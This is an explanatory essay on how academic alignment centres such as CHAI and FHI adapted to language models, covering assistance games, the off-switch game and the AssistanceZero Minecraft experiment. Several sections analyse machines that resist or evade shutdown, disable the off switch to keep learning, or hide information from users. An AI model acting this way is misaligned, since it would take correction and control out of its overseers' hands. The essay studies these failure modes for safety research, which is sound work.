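# How academic AI alignment groups founded before 2020 adapted to language models

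## The groups and their research before GPT-3

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users want. Between 2005 and 2018, academics founded five university centres that studied this problem or the larger questions around it. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Berkeley had the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

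Much of the five centres' work concerned machines that nobody had yet built. Their technical researchers usually pictured such a machine as an agent, a program that acts in the world to score as highly as possible on some measure. Language models came to lead the field after 2020. These are neural networks that engineers train to predict text, and usually train further to act as assistants or agents. The centres had different theories, staff and money when this change came, and they responded differently.

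### Five centres

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, with money from the donor James Martin. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history that FHI researcher Anders Sandberg wrote after the institute closed in April 2024, the early institute had three salaried researchers besides its director and wrote a good deal about the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central to FHI's work while Bostrom was writing a book on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. He began the book in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3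 million in 2018. Shortly before the pandemic, FHI reached about 40 staff, who worked on biological risks, the very long-run future, AI safety and AI governance, which is the study and design of laws, institutions and norms for AI.

The Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, the philosophy professor Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started CSER at Cambridge in 2012. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's first executive director. According to CSER's *About us*, the first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015, and the full-time team later grew to fourteen. AI was one of CSER's four subjects, along with biological risks, environmental risks and the management of extreme technological risk in general.

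CSER developed the plan for a second Cambridge centre. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, granted it £10 million over ten years, and it opened in 2016 with Price as director. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) said the centre's work would extend beyond CSER's focus on catastrophe, covering topics from autonomous weapons to machines more intelligent than people. The grant was to pay for about ten postdoctoral posts across Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Bostrom led the Oxford branch, and Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI, led the Berkeley one.

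Kinds of Intelligence, a Leverhulme project, had little connection to alignment theory when it started. According to the University of Cambridge, the project studies the intelligence of machines, humans and other animals, and ultimately aims to map the possible kinds of intelligence. Marta Halina, a philosopher, directed a team that included psychologists and computer scientists. They reasoned that nobody could predict the arrival of general machine intelligence, or judge its risks, while intelligence was so poorly defined.

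Of the five, only CHAI worked mainly on technical AI safety. Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, launched it in August 2016. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Russell's other funding at the time was roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from Leverhulme. By September 2020, CHAI had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, 5 staff, and branches at Michigan and Cornell, according to *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020). It aimed to develop "provably beneficial" AI, meaning systems whose good behaviour researchers could prove mathematically under stated assumptions.

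The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), the youngest of the groups, opened at Oxford in 2018 with the philosopher Hilary Greaves as its first director, and closed in July 2025. Its philosophers and economists, later joined by psychologists, studied what people should do if they want to do the most good, counting everyone's good impartially. AI was clearly not its original focus. The 2019 and 2020 publications listed in the institute's *History of GPI* deal with topics such as moral uncertainty and duties to future generations. Every paper listed under philosophy and the risks of AI is dated 2023 or later, though some may have been drafted earlier because journals are slow to publish.

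### The agent that maximises a reward

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, surveyed the technical field in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. The founding arguments he summarised start from the idea of a reward or utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score.

If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a trader can charge it a little for each of a series of swaps. The agent ends up with what it had at the start, but less money. A powerful AI system, the argument goes, would not let others take its resources this way. According to theorems in decision theory, an agent whose preferences are consistent enough to avoid such traps will choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and more control over the future, so a highly capable maximiser will tend to seek control whatever its utility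 function is. If that function differs even slightly from what people want, the system and people are in conflict. FHI researchers had developed two theses that support this reasoning: any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal, and very different goals lead agents to use similar dangerous means.

The argument had a known gap. One can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function if one chooses the function afterwards, so the theorems do not show that an AI system will pursue goals in the sense that makes it dangerous. That premise rested on intuition and on conceptual arguments, which Shah still thought quite strong.

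Russell's group, CHAI, assumed that AI agents would be built and looked for a better kind. In what Russell called the "standard model" of AI, the designer writes down an objective and treats it as complete and correct, and the machine optimises it. The group's usual example was social media, where algorithms that maximise "engagement" had, in its view, pushed users toward extremes. CHAI proposed replacing the standard model with three principles. The machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer, its designers leave it explicitly uncertain about what those preferences are, and it treats human behaviour as evidence about them. The group formalised this idea as the assistance game, a two-player game in which a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. When the centre launched, Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible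 AI*, described its goal as training systems to understand what a person really wants, instead of relying on their initial programming alone.

Inferring people's goals from their behaviour is difficult because people make mistakes. A person who loses at chess might have wanted to lose or might just be a poor player, and the moves alone do not show which. A machine therefore needs a human model, which predicts what a person with given goals will do. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* notes that there is no clear way to separate people's values from their errors of belief and planning, and that a wrong human model can lead the machine to infer the wrong goals. FHI's technical work took other approaches, including isolating an AI system, making it indifferent to certain facts, and letting operators interrupt it safely. These, too, were mostly designs for an agent that would otherwise keep pursuing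 its reward.

### Drexler's dissent

Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought this whole line of research had started from a wrong premise. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that the rational agent was an idealised picture of a human decision-maker, which researchers had applied to machines without good reason.

Drexler (2019) gives the simplest version of his own view in a set of slides from January 2019, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks. He argues that research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI will gradually automate it too, and each improvement will speed up the next. In his account, the result is a growing stock of services that eventually covers any task people want done, including making new services. Together these services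 are general, without any single machine needing to be. In a talk at EA Global (2018), a conference of the effective altruism movement, Drexler called agents useful products but denied that they were central.

Drexler's favourite example in the report is translation. A translation system takes in one text, produces another, and is then finished. It might translate better if it knew a great deal of psychology, history and chemistry. But if engineers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it applies all of that knowledge to the text it is given, and it isn't useful to describe it as an agent with plans for the future of the world. Drexler's main disagreement with the agent theorists was over whether great knowledge and skill bring far-reaching goals with them, and he held that they need not.

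In a second proposal, made in 2019, Drexler suggested training models on news, fiction, law, advice columns and other writing to predict which actions people would approve of, and then using the predictions to guide other AI systems. This must have seemed less striking then than it does now. Drexler credited Russell with the observation that written records hold this kind of evidence, and CHAI's launch plans had mentioned learning values from text and video. CHAI meant to infer a reward function from such material, while Drexler wanted only a good predictor.

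Critics replied that a single system, trained as a whole, would eventually outperform a collection of modular services. Drexler's side answered that services can coordinate and that machines benefit from specialising, as people do. In the report, Drexler also warned that services could empower malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build.

Sandberg, a colleague of Drexler's, judged in 2024 that the report "prefigured many of the later developments". He was about half right. Language models acquired broad knowledge without anyone first giving them goals in the world, and models of human approval became a standard part of training. But Drexler had expected separate systems for different services, and a single language model turned out to be able to translate, summarise, converse and write code. The report's critics were closer to right about how far these abilities would be combined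 in one system.

### How a language model is made

Training usually has three stages. In the first, pretraining, engineers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, its error is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. An algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. The result is a program that continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both are common in print.

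The second stage is fine-tuning. People write examples of the behaviour they want, such as an instruction followed by a good reply, and engineers continue the same training on this much smaller set.

The third is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. The fine-tuned model produces two replies, A and B, to the same request, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices engineers train a separate network, the reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. A common assumption links scores to choices:

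probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If two replies have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either one, and the larger the gap, the more likely they are to prefer the higher-scoring reply. The engineers then train the language model to earn higher scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. Because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, training without the penalty tends to find odd replies that score well but that people dislike.

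OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, published GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had only been pretrained, and it surprised researchers by taking on new tasks from a description and a few examples in its input, with no further training. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, had been through all three training stages. It brought the technology to the general public and surprised people outside the field, including governments. In late 2026, language models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading companies that build them.

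### What this upset

Alignment researchers used to worry that a designer would write down the wrong reward. For a language model, nobody writes down a reward for outcomes in the world. Pretraining has a target, but it concerns text, and RLHF learns its reward from people's choices. The older theory remained useful because a learned reward can also be wrong, and turning choices into scores requires a model of how people choose, though a crude one. Since 2024, companies have also trained models heavily on mathematics and programming tasks where a program checks the answer, which is close to using a hand-written reward again.

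CHAI's researchers had asked how a machine could work out a person's aims by watching what the person does. The user of a language model instead types a request in ordinary language, and the model's training on human writing supplies much of what the request leaves unsaid. Conveying a goal had therefore become much easier than it was in their theory, though the model might still not reliably act on the request.

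In 2019, a doctoral student could test an idea about reward in a small simulated world with modest equipment. After 2020, private companies built and owned the leading systems and decided how far outsiders could look inside them. CHAI had hoped to win over industry by demonstrating better products built on its own model of AI, possibly including recommender systems and personal assistants, but the companies built a working assistant first, using a different approach.

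CHAI's plans from September 2020, published four months after GPT-3, do not mention language models. The omission alone is weak evidence that CHAI did not see their importance, because four months is a short time in which to rewrite a research programme. Russell proposed to rebuild search, planning and reinforcement learning for machines with uncertain objectives, and to develop the theory of assistance games with many humans and many machines. The plans also describe a "gaping hole" in AI research, the lack of a solid theory of why a machine should know things, reason and plan when it could simply learn a rule that maps its history to its next action. A language model is such a rule, with the preceding text as the history and the next token as the action.

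### Four kinds of response

A group *changes course* when it makes language models its main object of study and adopts new methods for them, as researchers from the Kinds of Intelligence project did when they moved from comparing minds to evaluating language models. *Carrying over* means applying an existing theory or test to language models, as Berkeley researchers did when they used their mathematics of learning from human choices to analyse RLHF. A group *holds course* when it continues its earlier programme with the same objects and methods. For example, *CHAI 2022 Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) reprinted the 2020 research overview almost word for word. *Dispersal* means that people leave a group and do the new work elsewhere, as Shah did on moving from CHAI to the company DeepMind.

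One group can show several of these at once. The report in which Russell repeated the old overview also lists 54 new papers and six students who had finished their doctorates and taken jobs at DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. The repeated overview and the departures establish little without a look at the work itself. An overview may be out of date, and students leave every university, so a departure counts as dispersal only if the person then works on language models somewhere else.

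## Assistance games, the theory that Berkeley kept

CHAI, the Berkeley centre, built its research programme on assistance games. Its researchers were publishing theorems about these games in 2016 and still were in 2026. Whether they were right to persist depends largely on the theory's central claim, that a machine unsure of its goal will let people correct it.

### The definition

In an assistance game, a human H and a machine M act in the same world. The game has these parts:

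- *S*, the set of states the world can be in
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴹ, the actions open to the human and to the machine
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, describes what this particular human wants
- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴹ; θ), the reward, which both players receive
- a probability distribution from which chance draws the first state and θ, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

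Only the human sees θ, but both players know the distribution it came from. At each step, both observe the state, choose an action and see what the other did. The human's policy, or rule for choosing actions, can depend on θ, while the machine's depends only on the history of states and actions, so the human's behaviour is its only evidence about θ. The best pair of policies maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜᴴ, *a*ₜᴹ; θ).

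*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to two sources. In 2014 Alan Fern and three colleagues described an assistant that helps someone whose goal it cannot see. They treated the human as part of the environment, with fixed habits for the assistant to predict. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the human a second player, who may behave differently because the machine is watching. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming the behaviour earns nearly as much of that reward as possible. But a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the task poorly, because they don't stop to show where the spare coffee is.

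The Berkeley paper illustrates this with a small game in which a human and a machine make paperclips and staples. The human first makes two items, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. If she considers only her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The machine learns only that she prefers paperclips, and if it started with no idea how strongly, it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the machine infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She has a reason to teach the machine her preferences, even though no rule requires it, because the two players share a reward.

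Finding the best pair of policies is hard. The 2016 paper proved that the machine needs to keep only the current state and its probabilities for θ, which turns the two-player problem into a planning problem for one. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Researchers could still solve only tiny games. Russell presented the theory, along with his favourite line about machines and off switches, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", to general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

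### The off switch

The line means that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. Their machine is considering a single action but does not know how much that action is worth to the human. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer, which means announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the machine off.

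Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

| Machine's choice | Contribution if the action is good (0.6) | Contribution if it is bad (0.4) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 | 0.4 × −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 0.6 × 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability ε | 0.6 × 10(1 − ε) | 0.4 × −20ε | 6 − 14ε |

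Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 6, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. The paper's first theorem shows more generally that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This is because the human's choice whether to press the switch is information about the action's value, and free information cannot hurt a decision-maker.

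However, the human's choice must carry information. If the human decided by coin toss whether to press the switch, deferring would be worth −1, half the value of acting, and the machine would do better to switch itself off. In general, deferring beats switching off only when 6 − 14ε is above 0, so ε must be below 3/7, or about 43%.

That is a generous margin, but it shrinks as the machine becomes more confident, and a machine that is certain defers only to a human who never errs. If the probability of +10 rises from 0.6 to 0.95, acting at once yields 8.5 and deferring yields 9.5 − 10.5ε, so the machine does better to act than to consult a human who errs one time in ten.

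Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought some of this was appropriate, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. In their calculations, a machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence about the customer, so designers cannot ensure safety by making it as uncertain as possible. Excess uncertainty made the machine defer more readily but do less good, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

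Their analysis of fallible humans relied on convenient assumptions, including a bell curve for the machine's beliefs and a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reached the original conclusion using a different model, in which a human of limited rationality signals her preferences to the machine. They describe uncertainty about the human's utility as necessary for the machine to leave the switch alone. It is not sufficient, and the main objections to the theory concern what other conditions are required.

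### A machine with the wrong beliefs

The theorem assumes that the machine's probabilities are sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens after a programming mistake. The research had funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that had long worked on the shutdown problem.

Carey's machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a sign error in its code and computes 2 + 52θ instead, which gives either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than 1, so this machine takes the risky option whatever it learns about θ from the human. In 5% of cases the machine has the error and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 takes 2.5 off the average payoff. Since no outcome is worth more than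 2, the average payoff is negative whatever the human does.

A shutdown command does not help, because the faulty machine treats it as more evidence about θ and carries on. If programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can order the safe option and shut down any machine that takes the risky one, which yields 0.9 on average. But if a faulty machine can find a path that avoids the point where the human gives the command, it will take that path. Carey also tried giving the machine a reward for shutting down equal to the reward it would otherwise have expected. This worked when the detour slightly reduced the machine's reward, but failed when the detour slightly increased it.

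Smitha Milli and colleagues at Berkeley had already proposed a partial safeguard in 2017. Their machine simply obeys for a trial period, checks how well its model predicts the human's orders, and keeps obeying if the predictions are poor. Carey's counterexample is a machine whose software cannot distinguish a better action from a worse one. Because it gives both actions the same label, it predicts the human perfectly, passes its own check, and then always performs the worse action. Carey proposed adding a small shutdown module that engineers could verify and that the rest of the system would have no incentive to remove. He thought such a system could be described within the Berkeley framework. This is a reasonable solution, but it gives up much of the theory's appeal, which was that obedience would follow from uncertainty without special code.

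A wrong model of the human does similar damage, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows with an example about building blocks. Two blocks stand in a stack, and the human wants either shape A or shape B. If she wants A, her only useful move is to put a block at the side. If she wants B, the side and the top are equally good. The machine assumes that she builds as she would if she were alone, so it expects a side block with certainty under A and with probability one half under B. If the machine initially gives A a probability of *b*, a side block raises this to 2*b*/(1 + *b*) by Bayes' rule. When *b* is below one third, the result is still below one half, and the machine finishes shape B. A block on top would confirm B, so the human has no move that gets her shape A. Assuming that she is more rational does not help.

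The two Princeton researchers repair this by having the machine assume that the human is trying to teach it. Someone who wanted B and knew that a machine was watching would put the block on top, because only B allows that. The machine can therefore infer from a block at the side that the person wants A. The researchers proved that one round of this reasoning produces the best possible policies in games where each goal can be matched to a distinctive action. Others had worried that people may not be teaching, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the repair makes a machine more responsive to what people do either way. Their proof does not extend to goals that no single action can tell apart, which probably include most of what people want from an assistant.

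A more drastic solution is to stop inferring rewards at all. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) argue for this because even a slightly wrong reward function can lead to direct harm. Their assistant instead acts to increase the human's empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's actions influence what happens later. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the 2016 papers, is also an author of this one, so researchers inside Berkeley as well as outside it were looking for alternatives to θ.

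### A machine that has learned enough

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. The paper ends by warning that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

The worked example shows why. Suppose the machine can learn what the action is worth by watching the human for a while. It could disable the switch, watch, and act only if the action turned out to be good. That yields 6, the same as deferring to a human who never errs and more than deferring to one who sometimes does. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and others call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. A machine has no reason to defer once it has learned everything people can teach it, and if it expects to reach that point, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

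This does little harm if the machine reaches the right answer, since it will then do what people want. It is dangerous if the machine has learned everything it can and settled on the wrong answer, perhaps because its initial beliefs excluded the right one. The objection therefore relies on something like Carey's, but adds that uncertainty protects only temporarily against a bad starting point.

Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in replies printed in the Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell thought MIRI had misunderstood the proposal. MIRI's example was a machine certain of a terrible goal, which he said could arise only if the designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. With a broad prior, he argued, the machine would keep asking permission. Even "keep observing" is an action people might want to stop, for instance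 if the machine is blocking a railway line while it observes. And if the machine's final goal were 0.1% off, Russell argued, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine could stop asking before it was certain, once it expected the benefit of further evidence to be smaller than the loss from gathering it. He held that, by then, any learning rule that anyone knows how to write down would have an average goal far from human values. People would be unable to switch off a machine with a flawed rule, and they would have no need to switch off one with a perfect rule.

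Yudkowsky seems to be right on the narrow point that in these games the incentive to defer runs out when the machine has nothing left to learn. Russell said that a machine certain of the human's decision is indifferent between deferring and going ahead. They disagreed mainly over how wrong the machine could be by then. Russell's 0.1% measures an error by its effect on people, but a small programming mistake can have a large effect. In Carey's example, a single wrong sign turned −50 into +54. Russell's reply requires a prior that allows for whatever people turn out to want, and no one in the exchange supplied one.

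### Humans who see less than the machine

The original off-switch game also assumed that the human knows everything the machine knows, which is least plausible for the powerful systems that make people want an off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a CHAI paper that Russell co-wrote, dropped this assumption. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files, and an assistant has code that may do it. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, while the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

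| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

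Garber and colleagues proved that a machine can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, the machine may defer less when the human is better informed or when it can send a brief message before acting. In a variant of the file game, for example, the assistant asks less often when the user has more precise information about the operating system. This can happen because asking is itself a message. In the first file game, the user can infer from being asked that the code is modern. New information on either side can change which message is most useful, and therefore when the assistant asks.

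The users in these examples are better off for not being asked, so the assistants are not acting against them. The paper shows that getting the best result and keeping the human in charge are different aims, even for two perfect reasoners who want the same thing. People want an off switch mainly in case the machine's goal turns out to be wrong, and they may have to accept a somewhat less useful assistant to get that protection.

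Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, asked whether an assistant that shares its user's goals would ever hide information. The researchers, from CHAI and Carnegie Mellon University, found three reasons why it might:

- It knows something it cannot say. A user is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the rest of the system, so it deletes the others from the list.
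- It wants to learn a preference. A user has to choose between two similar computers, and the assistant makes one of them look like a different type, to see which type the user picks.
- The user makes mistakes. One setting of a command is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact value, while a short summary tells the user only which setting is better, so that the better one looks worth 4 on average. A user who errs more often when options seem close earns about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, on the standard formula for noisy choices.

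The first two reasons disappear if the assistant and the user can talk freely. The authors doubt that real conversation meets this condition, since it takes time and people misunderstand each other. They also avoid the word "deception". A user who knows the assistant's policy will have less information but will not be systematically misled, although few users of a real assistant know its policy.

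### Why language models seemed to make the theory obsolete

In this work, CHAI's theorists kept their earlier approach and updated the examples. The older papers featured robots and coffee, while the newer ones describe people installing software and running commands. The mathematics in the newer papers does not include a language model.

In assistance theory, a machine has an explicit list of things the human might want and updates the probability of each as it watches the human. Nobody knows how to write such a list into a language model. Training can reward a model for asking questions and accepting correction, but many internal procedures would produce that behaviour on the training examples, and only some would still produce it elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten reported a version of this objection as MIRI's first reason for doubting CHAI, ahead of fully updated deference. Russell answered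 that it applied only to deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and that future systems might combine such networks with parts that engineers program directly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, already combined a network with old-fashioned search. Russell's answer depended on future AI being a different kind from the one that companies were then scaling up.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 CHAI paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, made the best argument that the theory still applied. It contrasted two ways of using human feedback. In *reward learning*, which includes RLHF, the system first learns a reward function from people and then acts to maximise it. In *assistance*, a single policy both learns and acts for as long as it runs, so it can take account of what it will learn later.

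Their leading example is a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere. The robot does not know which filling she prefers. Every pie needs dough, so it can make the dough now and ask about the filling when she is free. It can also skip questions whose answers would not change what it does. A system that finishes learning before it starts acting cannot plan like this. As Garber and colleagues summarise the argument, combining learning and acting lets useful behaviour such as teaching and active learning emerge without anyone designing it.

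A chat assistant's position is much like the robot's. Someone who asks it for a short summary of a document for a manager has not said what the manager already knows. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF handles such gaps badly because it trains a model to produce single replies that people rate highly, which discourages clarifying questions and hedging. Autocomplete coding assistants could not ask questions at all. Emmons and colleagues treat RLHF itself as a way of playing an assistance game in which the human can only pick the better of two samples. On this view, the companies had adopted a very restricted version of the game, with known incentives to mislead the rater.

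In 2021, shortly before joining the MIT faculty, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the 2016 papers, made a more modest case on the podcast AXRP. On this account, the assistance game is a tool for analysing how information about what people want gets into a system. A large language model may have trillions of parameters, while its developers make perhaps hundreds of decisions about what data to train it on. It is fair to ask whether those decisions, and the human writing in the data, convey enough about what people want.

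This modest version is more convincing. The theory gives a standard for how a deployed assistant should behave when it is unsure what someone wants, and language models have made that standard relevant to far more people than robots did. It helps much less with training. Developers might get an assistant that asks good questions by having people rate whole conversations instead of single replies, without solving an assistance game. Chat assistants are unsure what their users want, which shows that CHAI picked a lasting problem but leaves open whether its methods were the way to solve it.

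The group kept working on the methods. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a 2026 paper by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a human and an assistant who play such a game repeatedly. Laidlaw and colleagues put the approach to a practical test in the building game Minecraft, where they tried to train a useful assistant in a world with more than a handful of possible goals.

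## Making assistance games work at scale

Before 2025, the assistance games that researchers could solve were usually played on small two-dimensional grids and had fewer than twenty possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Larger games required far more computation and an accurate model of the human. Laidlaw and seven Berkeley colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, addressed both problems with an algorithm called AssistanceZero. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 as evidence that CHAI's theory could compete with the usual way of training assistants.

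### A house that only the human can see

The test takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. A human and an assistant share a world of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The human has a blueprint of a house. The assistant sees the blocks and the human's actions but not the blueprint, and the two cannot talk.

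The blueprint serves as θ, the hidden reward parameter. The score depends on how many blocks the players would still have to place or break to finish the house. A correct action reduces that number by one and earns both players a point, while an incorrect action loses them a point each.

Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at over 10⁴⁰⁰, but that counts arrangements of blocks, most of which look nothing like a house. The blueprints came from a collection of houses that people had built when asked to build whatever they liked, shrunk where necessary to fit. Such houses have regularities that an assistant can learn. Some kinds of help, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the blueprint, while others, such as adding the final decorations, require a lot.

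### Why the standard algorithm failed

If the human's habits are fixed, an assistance game becomes a one-player problem with hidden information. Engineers often use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for such problems, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that companies have also used for RLHF. PPO lets a program act many times and then makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. A program trained with PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint.

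Without the blueprint, this assistant built 0% of the house on average. The simulated human placed or broke 203 blocks with the assistant and 200 when working alone.

Laidlaw and colleagues blame noise in the reward. Because both players receive the same reward, the assistant's score depends on the human's work as well as its own. Even a sensible guess about the next block often turns out wrong and loses a point. An episode can last 1,500 steps, which makes it hard to trace a result to any one action. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing.

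The researchers tried several repairs, and the best combination raised the assistant's share of the house to 7.2%. One repair rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since an assistant might stop the human from acting in order to do the work itself. The theory was attractive because the shared reward is supposed to make such an assistant safe, and this repair gave up the shared reward.

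### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, whose search needs to know what position each move leads to and who has won at the end. In an assistance game, the next position also depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both. Its neural network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, or heads:

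- The *policy* head gives a probability for each action the assistant might take.
- The *value* head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The *goal* head gives, for every cell, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
- The *human-action* head gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

AlphaZero has the first two heads, and the Berkeley researchers added the others. Before each action, the assistant runs a tree search, which repeats these steps:

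1. From the current position *h*, the search picks the assistant action *a* with the highest value of *Q*(*h*, *a*) + *c* π(*a* | *h*) √*N*(*h*) / (1 + *N*(*h*, *a*)). Here *Q* is the average result of trying that action so far, π is the policy head's probability, *N*(*h*) counts all the tries from this position, *N*(*h*, *a*) counts the tries of this action, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours actions that look promising but that the search has rarely tried.
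2. It draws a human action at random, using the human-action head's probabilities.
3. It works out the new position and estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's probabilities. If that head gives stone a probability of 0.8 in some empty cell, placing stone there is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.
4. It continues until it reaches a position it has not examined before, adds the value head's estimate of what would follow, and uses the total to update *Q* for every action along the path.

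During training, the search makes 100 such passes. The assistant then picks an action at random, favouring those that the search tried most often.

The policy head learns to match the search's choices, and the value head learns to predict the rewards the players later collected. The human-action head learns from the action the human took. The goal head learns from the true blueprint, which the training program has access to but the assistant never receives as input. A fifth term in the training formula stops the goal head from drifting towards the most recent houses. Removing this term reduced the assistant's share of the building from 25% to 18%.

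The goal head outputs 11,000 probabilities, ten for each of 1,100 cells, whereas listing a probability for every possible goal would require more than 10⁴⁰⁰. This works because a blueprint consists of cells that the game scores separately. Few requests to a language model can be divided as easily into parts that can be scored on their own.

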